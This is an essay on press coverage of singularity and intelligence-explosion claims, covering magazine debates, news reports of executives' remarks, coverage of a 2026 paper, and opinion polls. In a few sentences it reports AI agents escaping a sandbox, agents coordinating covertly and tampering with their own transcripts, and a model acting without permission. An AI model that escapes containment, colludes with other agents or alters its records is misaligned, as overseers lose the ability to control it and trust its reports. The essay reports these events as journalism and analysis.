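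The subtitle of Jones's Spectrum article said that nanobots could repair and improve the body but would be "more bio than bot". The contents page, however, said that they "violate the laws of physics", which the Foresight Institute noticed is a different claim. Living cells already contain molecular machines, so physics can't forbid such machines altogether. A commenter on *The hard limits of hard nanotech* adds that Drexler's first paper on the subject proposed starting with proteins, so Drexler and Jones may agree more than their supporters think.

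Editing also strengthened the claims in Hanson's article. In his last draft, he wrote that our grandchildren's economy "might" amaze us and "may" follow a break as dramatic as the industrial revolution. In the printed version, we "would" be amazed, and he "expects" the break. A reader who later quoted either man from the magazine could have quoted a stronger claim than he meant to make.

### What Vinge told readers to watch for

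The special report ended with Vinge, who replied to the sceptics and considered what people might notice as a singularity approached. That depends on its speed. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, he describes a "hard takeoff" in which one experiment succeeds and transforms the world within hours. Such an event would give almost no warning. He had described the slower alternative, a soft takeoff, in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005). In that case there would be plenty of signs, but people might disagree about when the singularity began and whether it had ended.

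He gave two reasons to think a hard takeoff possible. The first was the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm, which spread across the internet within minutes in 2003. But the worm only copied itself without improving, so it shows how fast an AI could spread once built, not how fast it could improve. The second was that early humans changed the world orders of magnitude faster than other animals could. This supports a large jump in speed, but the human changes took many thousands of years, so they give no basis for predicting a takeoff within hours.

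### Famous names, short answers

Spectrum also published "Tech Luminaries Address Singularity", in which well-known figures said briefly whether and when they expected one. The answers below are paraphrased.

| Respondent | Will there be a singularity? | Reason or qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Steven Pinker, psychologist | Never | Being able to imagine a future doesn't make it likely or even possible |
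| Gordon Moore, co-founder of Intel | Unlikely, at least for a long time | Human ability involves more than intellect, including skilled use of the body |
| Jeff Hawkins, founder of Palm Computing | Never, if it means an exponential rise in machine intelligence | Machines will need time and training in each field |
| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | Perhaps, but probably not for a couple of centuries | Life and intelligence are more complex than believers think |
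| T. J. Rodgers, founder of a chip company | Never | If such things existed, we would have seen one by now |
| John Casti, complexity researcher | Yes | Only the timing is in doubt |
| Esther Dyson, technology investor | The kind that interests her will come from biology | She isn't thinking mainly of machines |

Several eminent people on the panel rejected the idea in 2008, but the editors picked the names, so the panel can't show how common that view was. Readers don't know who else the magazine asked. Hanson was more open in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the debate he organised in 1998. He published his list of 34 invitations, so readers can see that only 13 people commented.

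Adding up the answers would also be a mistake. Hawkins rejected a rapid, exponential rise in intelligence, while Dyson had a biological change in mind, so someone could agree with both. The respondents' expertise varied in relevance too. Moore knew as much as anyone about how chips improve, but he relied on a point about human bodies and admitted he didn't know why he felt sceptical.

Others who cite Moore tend to leave out that admission. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a student page at Stanford, presents him as arguing that a singularity is unlikely ever to occur because the human brain is so complex. This turns his hesitation into a technical argument, backed by his reputation for Moore's law. He is a good source on the narrower question of whether exponential trends can last, because he said in 2005 that trends such as his own cannot continue for ever.

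IEEE Spectrum used the format again in June 2017 with *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017), which included Kurzweil, Brooks and Hanson on when computers would match the human brain. Writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Crowder (2017) noted that one expert expected this by 2029 and another in "maybe many hundred years". That range fairly represents the disagreement, but it gives readers no way to choose between the two predictions.

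### A warning, a profile and a debate

In April 2000, Wired published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. After a single mistake, a replicating organism or machine could keep spreading, unlike a bomb, which explodes only once. He proposed giving up some lines of research altogether.

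Joy argued against his own industry's interests, which makes his sincerity easier to believe. But he was an expert on software, and much of his case depended on biology and on Drexler's nanotechnology, which Jones later disputed. Writers still rely on his authority for other purposes. UnHerd, for example, calls the essay "stunning" and cites it on machines replacing human workers.

Time's cover story of February 2011, "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal" by Lev Grossman, was largely a profile of Kurzweil. It begins in 1965 with the 17-year-old Kurzweil on a television show, playing music composed by a computer he had built. The article includes objections, among them the biologist Dennis Bray's argument that living cells are far more complicated than electronic circuits. But because it is a profile, readers learn much more about Kurzweil than about his forecast. The opening anecdote shows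 that he was a gifted inventor but doesn't explain why 2045 is the right date, which the cover line presented as certain.

Debates often lead participants to define their terms. In Gizmodo's *Is it time to give up on the Singularity*, one participant asks his opponent, Ramez Naam, for a definition to make sure they are discussing the same thing. Naam replies that he fully believes smarter-than-human machines are possible in principle. Their disagreement is therefore about what would follow, which the headline doesn't convey.

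The best-known exchange of this kind took place in MIT Technology Review in October 2011. In "The Singularity Isn't Near", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that faster hardware would not be enough. They said that software with human-level intelligence would also require a scientific understanding of how the mind works, which doesn't grow exponentially. They described a "complexity brake": as scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they need more specialised knowledge to make further progress, and their theories become more complicated. Allen and Greaves argued that a singularity would need breakthroughs whose timing nobody can plan, not that it is impossible.

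Kurzweil replied a week later that Allen had not dealt with the arguments in his book. Individual inventions may be unpredictable, he wrote, but their combined effect can follow a smooth trend, just as a gas follows simple laws even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. He also thought the brain was simpler than it looked. The human genome contains only about 50 million bytes of information after compression, which he argued is too little to specify each of the brain's connections, so it must describe a few basic structures that repeat many times.

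The genome argument limits how long the instructions for growing a brain can be, but the brain could still be hard to understand because short instructions can produce very complicated behaviour. A cell, a body and years of experience also shape an adult brain.

Language models have since weakened both positions. Engineers built them from a fairly simple structure repeated many times and trained them on huge amounts of text. They didn't first need the theory of the mind Allen and Greaves thought essential, or the detailed brain research Kurzweil was counting on. Chan and colleagues' model includes a more general form of the complexity brake as β, the rate at which new ideas become harder to find. Allen and Greaves treated the brake as strong enough to prevent a singularity by 2045 but didn't measure it.

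### AGI as a conspiracy theory

In the 2025 MIT Technology Review article "How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time", Will Douglas Heaven examined the people who believe in AGI and traced how the idea spread from a small group of enthusiasts to the largest technology companies. He compared it to a conspiracy theory because its meaning is flexible, its predicted arrival keeps getting pushed back, and its followers feel they have seen a truth others miss. Believers also expect AGI to bring either salvation or doom, much like Zorpette's "rapture".

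This history helps explain why investors and politicians accept large claims on thin evidence. It also shows the need for fixed definitions, since nobody can refute a prediction whose meaning changes whenever a deadline passes. But an idea can attract believers for bad reasons and still be true, and forecasters can push back a date without being dishonest. The comparison also fits claims about automated AI research less well, because outsiders can test at least some of them against task data.

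Klainerman's sceptical 2026 essay is a better guide than the 2008 pieces to what would count as evidence, because it examines particular self-improving systems. The 2008 writers had no such systems and had to argue from brains, charts and the history of invention.

### The objections of 2008, eighteen years later

Koch and Tononi's picture test has become outdated the fastest. Current AI models routinely describe the objects in photographs and how they relate, although they still make mistakes. Few people take this as proof of consciousness, and Koch and Tononi later argued that conventional computers have almost no integrated information, the property the test was supposed to detect, whatever software they run.

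Horgan's case against Kurzweil's idea of immortality remains strong, because neuroscientists still can't read out a person's memories and upload a mind. But his objection to machine intelligence in general has failed, because AI advanced without anyone decoding the brain. That progress also overtook Hanson's preferred route, but his economic argument applies to any machine that can replace a skilled worker and is cheap to copy. Chan and colleagues use similar reasoning to estimate how many automated researchers a lab could run.

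Economists have proposed a way to test that argument. IEEE Spectrum (2018) described a 2015 paper in which William Nordhaus reasoned that automation should make productivity grow faster and faster before a singularity. Productivity growth was weak at the time, and he saw no systematic rise in unemployment. These trends are good evidence that a broad economic transformation had not begun by 2015. They are less useful for warning of an explosion that starts inside a few AI labs, because it could be well under way before national statistics showed it.

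Hofstadter, one of the luminaries, has changed his mind. In June 2022 he and Pinker were still on the sceptical side of an email debate, more struck by the blunders of the language model GPT-3 than by its abilities (Aaronson, 2022, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*). In a later interview, quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said that AI might very soon be far more intelligent than people and that the speed of the change was "quite terrifying".

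He had defended the opposite view for years and gained nothing obvious by giving it up, so his reversal deserves more attention than another warning from a lifelong believer. But he was reacting to what AI systems could do, not to evidence that they were building better AI systems.

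## How does the daily press handle a claim that the singularity has begun?

On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk had posted a similar claim on X a few weeks earlier, according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. In May Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity". Daily reporters had to start from a few words that Altman hadn't explained, whereas magazine editors can choose a question and commission answers to it.

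In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the critic Marcus doubted that the remark was news. Musk had said much the same in January, and something similar the year before and in 2017. Altman had made the claim in a 2025 blog post. If the singularity has been arriving since 2017, nothing in July 2026 can have started it. Marcus calls such coverage "CEO said a thing" journalism, meaning stories in which the only news is an executive's statement and nobody checks it.

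He goes a little too far. Altman sees systems that OpenAI has not released, and investors act on what he says, so reporters have some reason to cover him. But that is mainly a reason to ask him what he meant and what he had seen. As far as Marcus knew, only he had asked any of the executives for a definition.

### Two reports on the same remark

Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* contains original reporting, including comments from two academics. It defines the singularity as a threshold beyond which people can't predict or control how technology evolves. It then introduces AGI and recursive self-improvement without making clear whether these would cause the singularity or are the same thing as it.

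Live Science reports that Musk's evidence was that AI systems had hacked outside organisations and solved open problems in mathematics. The hacking is relevant if "singularity" means a loss of control, and the mathematics is evidence of ability, but neither shows that AI is building better AI.

Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, told Live Science that the break-in at Hugging Face was a failure of sandboxing, the routine practice of running untrusted software in isolation. He designs such systems, so he is well qualified to explain how the agents got out, but his expertise is less relevant to what they did next. Chan and colleagues later described how about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, coordinated over a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. That behavior is more worrying than a sandboxing failure alone,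 but it isn't evidence of self-improvement.

Crowcroft accused Musk and the labs of "talking nonsense just to keep the hype afloat", but he also said that the point at which AI improvements come mainly from AI coding and optimising itself is "certainly a thing slowly arriving". One of the article's harshest sceptics had partly conceded Good's feedback loop, and this deserved a follow-up question. Crowcroft's own answer was that people have always used tools to make better tools, from flint to compilers, which translate code for a machine. This is true, but it leaves open how much of the work the tools now do.

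As further evidence against Altman, Live Science cited ARC-AGI, a test of how well AI learns unfamiliar skills. The best model had scored 30.2% on 24 July, while people score close to 100%. On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that a new model had scored 62.7% under the foundation's standard conditions, more than double the best score six weeks earlier. A reporter who uses a low test score to rebut a claim about rapid progress needs to say how fast the score is rising.

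The headline ends with the question of how anyone would know that a singularity had happened. In the article, the neuroscientist Anil Seth says that people could identify it only in hindsight. As with Kurzweil's "knee", an exponential curve looks steep ahead from every point on it, so the feeling of living at a turning point is not evidence for Altman's claim. According to the line below the headline, scientists suggest that *superintelligent* AI could take decades, but the forecast in the article is for *human-level* AI.

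The Week's article is a digest of commentary whose main quotations come from Forbes, The Conversation, Business Insider and Marcus's newsletter. It reports that Altman believes we have reached "the singularity" but never quotes his sentence. It adds its own definition of the term, a point at which people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. Readers could easily mistake that definition for Altman's.

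A headline phrased as a question lets editors report a claim without taking a position on it. Most of the answers The Week collected were no. Robert Szczerba, a technology executive, found no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control, though he thought AI was advancing unusually fast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, however, saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He compared the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, which a traveller can cross without noticing anything. On that view, a confident denial is as hard to justify as Altman's confident announcement that the singularity has begun.

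### Marcus tries out the definitions

Marcus did something the two news reports did not. He took several meanings of the word and checked each against the present.

| Meaning of "singularity" | Why Marcus thinks we haven't reached it | How strong the reason is |
|---|---|---|
| Technology grows beyond human control | People could still switch AI off and don't, mainly because of greed | Good on the machines, weaker on the companies, since greed can also keep a switch from being used |
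| People merge with computers | Nobody has done so | Conclusive |
| Nobody can foresee the future | He doesn't think so, and an entrepreneur dismissed the talk as PR | Weak, because PR can be true |
| Machines far surpass every person | AI can do at most two of ten expert-level tasks that he uses in a bet | Strong, though he is scoring his own test |
| An age of abundance arrives | It hasn't, and firms that cut staff are quietly rehiring | Good evidence about effects on the economy |

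The table omits the meaning of "singularity" that AI researchers now use most, Good's intelligence explosion. Marcus quotes Good's passage but tests only whether machines already far surpass people. A lab could speed up its own research long before its models could write an Oscar-worthy screenplay, one of the ten tasks. Altman's claim was less absurd in this sense than Marcus made it sound, but it still went beyond the evidence, since Chan and colleagues concluded two months later that AI had not yet reached the threshold for an explosion.

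Marcus thought Hassabis's "foothills" was a safer choice of word. It is safer for Hassabis. Nobody has said how close the "foothills" are to the singularity, so no event could prove him wrong.

### Can a model with fixed weights improve itself?

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, disputed the claim's premise in The Conversation, arguing that people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. They also argued that we imagine a mind behind AI's words because it talks like us. They called this "anthropomorphic seduction", as The Week reports, and thought it explained why a security failure at OpenAI sounded like a machine awakening.

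Their technical argument concerns a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Training sets these numbers, and they normally stay fixed once a company releases the model. A model that writes a thousand programs today will be no better at programming tomorrow, so, they argue, it can't be improving itself. Bostrom similarly compares working with AI to having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

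This is correct about a single model in use. But it rules out self-improvement altogether only if a model has to alter itself, and Good's argument that a machine could design *better machines* never required that. Suppose model A writes training code and practice problems for model B, and B does the same for C. C may be far more capable than A, even though none of the three changes after release. Chan and colleagues describe this route.

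Fixed weights do limit how fast such a loop can run. If each new generation needs a three-month training run, a single line of models can have at most four generations a year. Labs could shorten the wait by improving a model further after its initial training, which also changes its weights.

Riemer and Peter could reply that in all these cases a company is improving its product and AI is just one of its tools. That still fairly describes much of the work in 2026. But the disagreement is then about how much of the work people still do, which a lab can measure. Their argument works well against the idea of a program that wakes up and rewrites itself, which is probably what many readers imagine when they see "AI singularity" in a headline.

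### The "2025 study" of over 8,000 predictions

Live Science relied on "a 2025 study that analyzed over 8,000 predictions", without naming it, for the view that human-level AI may be decades away. Readers can identify the study from an earlier Live Science story, *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*, which reports on an analysis by Cem Dilmegani, principal analyst at the technology research company AIMultiple. That story calls his work both an "analysis" and a "study".

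The original is a page on the company's website. In the May 2025 edition of *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, Dilmegani counted 8,590 predictions by adding 5,288 survey respondents, 3,290 participants on the forecasting site Metaculus and 12 well-known entrepreneurs and researchers. The 3,290 is the sum of the participants in four Metaculus questions, so anyone who answered all four is counted four times.

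The survey total is also unreliable. The page describes nine surveys, whose respondents add up to 5,407. One, the AAAI survey of 475 people, didn't ask for a date, as the page notes. The page counts 550 people for Müller and Bostrom's survey, roughly the number invited, although only 170 answered. It also gives the number of surveys as five, ten and fifteen in different places.

Small errors then grew as the figures moved from one page to the next. This is what happened to the largest survey in the collection:

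| Where the result appeared | What it said about the 2023 survey |
|---|---|
| AI Impacts, which ran the survey | An even chance of machines outdoing workers at every task by 2047 |
| Dilmegani | Machines will reach this level by about 2040 |
| Live Science | AGI will arrive by 2040 "at the latest" |

An even chance by 2047 had become a deadline of 2040. The earlier Live Science story also contradicts itself. According to the line below its headline, scientists generally expect the singularity before 2040, but the text gives a 50% probability "between 2040 and 2061". This misreads Dilmegani, who meant that surveys differ on the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, and that their dates fall within that range. Someone who gives 2040 as that date thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI before the range begins.

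More seriously, the page treats "AGI" and "singularity" as the same thing. The surveys asked about machines that could do every task, 90% of economically relevant tasks, or 99% of paid ones, and one Metaculus question was about a Turing test, but none of these is a singularity. A writer who swaps the terms can make a forecast about job skills look like a prediction that humans will lose control.

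The blogger intuitivefred888 (2025) reposted an article about the AIMultiple page in *Humanity May Achieve the Singularity Within the Next 6 Months, Scientists Suggest*. The six months came from a single forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, one of the 12 named individuals. The text below the headline said that most respondents expected AGI within the next half-century. "Scientists suggest" therefore referred to one executive's forecast out of 8,590 predictions. The six-month period he forecast ended in the spring of 2026.

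The page also keeps changing. In February 2026 Dilmegani, in *AGI/Singularity*, gave the total as 9,800, from eight surveys, 15 individuals, a small team of forecasters and several prediction sites. This edition explains its method, a weighted average of the predictions made in each year within each category. If the predictions are about different events, their average isn't a predicted date for any of them. The edition also places Amodei at OpenAI, which he left years ago. In another edition, AIMultiple describes 11 surveys, 18 researchers and about 3,900 predictions from prediction sites.

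The "study" Live Science cited is a company's web compilation. It contains no new data from experts, and it is updated from time to time, so a reader who looks it up after reading an old story will find different numbers. It has some use as a list of links to real surveys. Live Science would have served its readers better by citing one of those surveys directly, with its date and its definition.

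### One paper, eight news reports

The press had firmer material two months later, on 28 September 2026, when Chan and colleagues published a long paper on how automated AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. They defined their terms and graded their own evidence, so readers can compare each press report with the paper.

Two news reports quoted part of the same sentence from the paper in their headlines: "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." In The Next Web, Stan (2026) left the first half out of the headline, *The window for action may close*, which gave the impression that time was already running out, but included it in the text. In Axios, Olson (2026) replaced the condition with a different one in the headline, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*. That condition is much easier to meet than an intelligence explosion,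 and some researchers think AI has already met it.

Olson also wrote that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, where the paper had "could". A few paragraphs later, under the label "Reality check", he reported that the authors consider an explosion far from certain and listed what might prevent it. Readers who finished the article would have got the right idea, but with this format many will have seen the error near the top and left before the correction.

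Stan's report is the more careful of the two. She kept the word "tentative" when reporting the extrapolation that AI may automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, and she noted that the authors were writing in a personal capacity. Without that note, a reader might suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the paper.

In Brazil, Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) described the 22 authors as coming "from companies such as" Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but only four of them list one of those companies on the title page. Most of the others work at universities or non-profit institutes. The headline, which warns that the pace of AI could become uncontrollable in the coming years, merges two separate statements. The paper forecasts much more automation of research within a few years, and it treats loss of control as a possible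 result of an intelligence explosion, for which it gives no date. The article's text is more accurate than its headline. It reports that the explosion hasn't begun and that the estimated tenfold speed-up assumes nothing else holds progress back.

Other newsrooms reported the paper less accurately. In South Korea, the headline of an article by the Seoul Shinmun's reporter 최 (2026), *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망”*, ends with a quotation that translates roughly as "if intelligence explodes, humanity perishes". The headline omits the paper's qualifier "in extreme cases", though the text includes it. The article then presents OpenAI's decision to shelve a model that had acted without permission as a sign that the authors' worry was already coming true, but their main worry was acceleration, not disobedience. At the news site inews24, 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, reported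 that the researchers thought most months-long AI projects could be automated within two years, but the paper attributed that forecast to "some tentative extrapolations".

The clearest mistake was in Paraguay's ABC Color, which reported in *22 gurús de la IA piden normas* (2026) that advances that used to take years now arrive in months. The research paper it covered gives this as the definition of an explosion that hasn't happened. The headline, about 22 experts who want rules to prevent an uncontrolled explosion, was accurate, so checking headlines alone would have missed the error.

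Some of these reports depend on others. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* relays a Guardian article to Romanian readers, but notes that Yann LeCun, who is often grouped with Hinton and Bengio as a "godfather" of AI, took no part in the paper. His absence shows that the signatories don't represent the whole field, though it doesn't prove that he disagreed with the paper.

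InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) carefully includes "possible" in its Greek headline. But it cites Axios for the obstacles that might prevent an explosion, even though the paper discusses them at length. Its account of the feedback loop closely follows *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a web summary by GovAI, the research centre where Alan Chan works. The summary states that the loop could accelerate progress by "overcoming frictions such as diminishing returns" and hard-to-automate tasks. The paper is more cautious, calling the evidence on computing power mixed and saying there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would hold progress back.

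Research on health news suggests that some overstatement begins with researchers and their press offices. *The Association Between Exaggeration in Health Related Science News and Academic Press Releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared British university press releases with the studies they described and the news stories that followed. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release did not. The study's design can't prove that the releases misled the reporters.

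None of the reports by Olson, 최 and 정 quotes anyone outside the group that signed the paper. An economist who has measured the returns to research could have briefly explained to readers why the result is uncertain. Instead, the criticism had to come from the signatories themselves, and readers saw only what each reporter chose to include.

### "As soon as next year"

On 19 November 2026, Defense One, an American news site about the military, published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). The full headline adds that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". With the hedges "may" and "as soon as", this strictly means only that some experts do not rule out 2027, though most readers will remember the year.

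The line below the headline refers instead to AI speeding up research and "potentially creating a runaway loop". Such a loop could start in 2027 and produce superintelligence later, or stall before it got there. In the opening quotation, an expert admits to having been badly wrong. The admission sounds honest, which makes the new forecast more persuasive, but a large past error is also a reason to doubt the next estimate.

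The same month, the AI Futures Project announced in the title of an update that the *intelligence explosion* now looked likely in 2027 after all. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the post. A headline writer who treated "explosion" and "superintelligence" as synonyms would misreport a forecast of when AI progress starts to accelerate as a forecast of when superintelligence arrives.

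NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* reports a forecast by Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, who told an Indian conference that superintelligence could be "a year to 18 months" away. The headline gives only the lower figure, but it names Turner, which is better than "experts say" because readers can see that the forecast is one person's. The article adds that he called AI's abilities "spiky", superhuman in mathematics but still lacking in common sense, and that researchers have no agreed threshold for superintelligence. Without one, someone who counts only mathematics could say that superintelligence has already arrived.

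Reporters have also misread forecasts in the other direction. In late December 2025 the AI Futures Project released new estimates, and The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years to a "doom timeline". According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, the forecasters complained that The Independent, The Guardian and The Washington Post had compared two different kinds of date. The old date was the single most likely year, while the new one was the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

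Reporters can mistake the gap between a forecast's most likely year and its median for a change in the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance, and 2029 and 2030 10% each, and spreads the rest over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chances add up to 45% by the end of 2029 and 55% by the end of 2030, so the median is 2030. A reporter who noted the most likely year in April and the median in December would announce a three-year delay, although the forecast had not changed.

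The newspapers were partly right. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that the group's new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its old one. The forecasters' overall judgment, which draws on more than the model, had moved less. The Independent quoted the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying that his group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when "AI 2027" came out, which undercuts the comparison in the same article.

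That story's headline also wrongly places an expert's warning about humanity's last technology "in" the doom timeline. The expert, Fazl Barez of Oxford, had no part in the forecast and told the newspaper that he disagreed with its dates. His warning applied only if nobody works out how to make AI safe.

Someone who followed only the headlines would have read that superintelligence was due in 2027, then that it was delayed until the 2030s, and then that it might come next year. The forecasters did change their minds, but some of the apparent shift came from newspapers comparing different kinds of dates.

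### Who sets the subject

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets, published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about an industry product, announcement or initiative. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and about one article in eight mentioned Elon Musk.

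Those figures describe the press before ChatGPT, and the coverage of July and August 2026 fits only half of the pattern. Academics supply most of the quotations in the Live Science article and about half of those in The Week. But executives' statements prompted both articles, and Musk still appears in them. The mix of sources can therefore look balanced even when companies decide what the story is about.

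*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2025) analysed 5,846 English-language articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. Attention to AI rose tenfold. Experts and political leaders became more central to the coverage, and reporters linked AI more often with danger. The study ends in 2023, so it can't show how the press treats automated research. It does suggest that coverage had become more open to warnings since 2018, when industry led it, and a claim about the singularity needs that openness to spread.

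In 2022 the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined more than 50 news articles and published *Eighteen Pitfalls to Beware of in AI Journalism*. Several of these pitfalls recur in the 2026 stories. One is describing software as if it had intentions, as The Week did when it wrote that an AI agent "went rogue", which draws attention to the agent and away from the company that ran it. Another is reporting a study's findings incorrectly, as ABC Color did. A third is suggestive imagery. Axios illustrated its report with a glitching warning sign, and 정's report used a picture made with ChatGPT, while The Next Web used a photograph of Hinton.

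Kapoor and Narayanan also warn against presenting a technology's limitations as something only "skeptics" believe. Both articles on Altman's remark do this. The Week wrote in its subheading that technology leaders say yes "but not everyone agrees", and Live Science wrote that others are "more skeptical". A reporter can check whether anyone has measured a runaway loop and report the answer as fact, without attributing it to one side.

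Some of the list's warnings need to be applied with care in 2026. A report on automated research has to compare AI with human skill, because the claim is that machines are taking over work that people do. The list discourages such comparisons, many of which were hype in 2022, but a reporter can make them sensibly by naming the task and saying how often the machine succeeds.

### When balance misleads

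False balance is the practice of giving two positions similar space when the evidence or expert opinion clearly favours one. The standard example is coverage of climate change. In *Balance as Bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) found that just over half of the articles they sampled from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002 gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming. Scientists had by then largely agreed that human activity was contributing. Although each article looked fair, together they misinformed people about the state of the science.

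The singularity is a harder case because the right balance depends on the claim. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 5.9% of the researchers thought that superintelligence already exists. A story that quoted one expert for and one against would make it look as if half the field held that view. For the poll's modest version of recursive self-improvement, the figure was 26.2%, so one supporter among every four experts quoted would be about right. On whether the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct, the typical answer in the AI Impacts surveys was "about even", so equal space is fair. The Cybernews poll was small, but support for the three claims differs enough to affect how a story should balance them.

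Reporters can use evidence as well as expert opinion. Climate reporters could rely on a century of measurements, but researchers have only a few contested estimates and some unpublished company data on the speed of a feedback loop. When the evidence is this thin, a reporter who covers each side in proportion to its share of experts may be reproducing little more than the experts' guesses.

Coverage can also be unbalanced in its choice of sources. In the two articles on Altman's remark, nearly all the people who think a singularity is under way are executives with something to sell, while most of those who doubt it are professors. Readers could conclude that only people with something to sell take the idea seriously. Chan and colleagues, whose paper appeared two months later, included university researchers such as Bengio and the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who think an explosion is possible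 and hadn't claimed it had started. A researcher like them would have given Live Science's readers the strongest version of the case. Bostrom comes closest to doing this in The Week.

### Who pays for AI reporting

Good reporting of this sort takes time and technical knowledge, and many newsrooms can't afford either. Philanthropists have paid for some of this reporting. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit, trains reporters and funds their placement in established newsrooms. Its donors have included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, both of which treat catastrophic risk from AI as a priority.

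Critics object that such money skews the news even if nobody interferes with individual articles. A donor who pays for ten reporters to cover the dangers of AI will get more stories on the subject than editors would have funded from their own budgets, though each may be accurate. Defenders reply that the newsroom's editors still assign and check the work, and that nobody would examine the companies closely without the grants. Both arguments can be right, because the first is about the amount of coverage and the second is about its quality.

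AI companies also put money into news organizations. OpenAI has paid for an expansion of Axios's local newsrooms and has a partnership with Future, which owns both Live Science and The Week. These arrangements don't seem to have made coverage of Altman much kinder. Live Science printed Crowcroft's charge of "nonsense", and The Week quoted Marcus's remark that Altman was "simply aping Elon". Two critical articles can't rule out subtler effects, such as editors choosing not to commission certain stories. A note at the foot of the page naming the funder or partner would at least let readers take the connection into account, whichever side the money came from.

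## Does coverage change what the public believes?

People who argue about how the press should cover AI usually assume that coverage changes readers' minds. Polls show that many Americans fear AI, but they can't show how much of that fear comes from the news. Experiments can measure this, but researchers have published few of them.

### Fear of losing control

In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely several predictions about AI were to come true at some point. Sixty-three percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become so advanced that people could no longer control it, and 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Only 20% thought the destruction of humanity very likely.

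Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. In the same list, 61% thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced to control. Since those figures add up to 124%, at least 24% of respondents thought both likely. That combination is defensible, because a machine needn't be cleverer than people to escape their control, but many respondents probably had no firm view. The published results also include no "not sure" answers, though 13% had just chosen that answer when asked about AI's effect on humanity. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, 49% expected superhuman AI within five years, which is also hard to reconcile with the 61%.

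Other pollsters have worded the question about human survival differently. YouGov asked 20,810 adults in 2023. Politico surveyed 2,064 in September 2026. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), written for conservative readers, and Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, written for progressive readers, both covered the results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared two weeks later.

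| Poll | When | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Politico | September 2026 | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% moderate or higher |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

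The questions in the table get easier to agree with as the figures rise from 46% to 73%. A person can be somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival while thinking it very unlikely to destroy humanity. Politico's 63% includes 26% who saw only a "moderate" risk and 37% who chose one of the two stronger answers. Fear may well have grown since 2023, but these four figures don't measure by how much.

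The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 64% of adults in an AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. These answers reflect priorities, and people can want a safeguard without expecting the harm it is meant to prevent.

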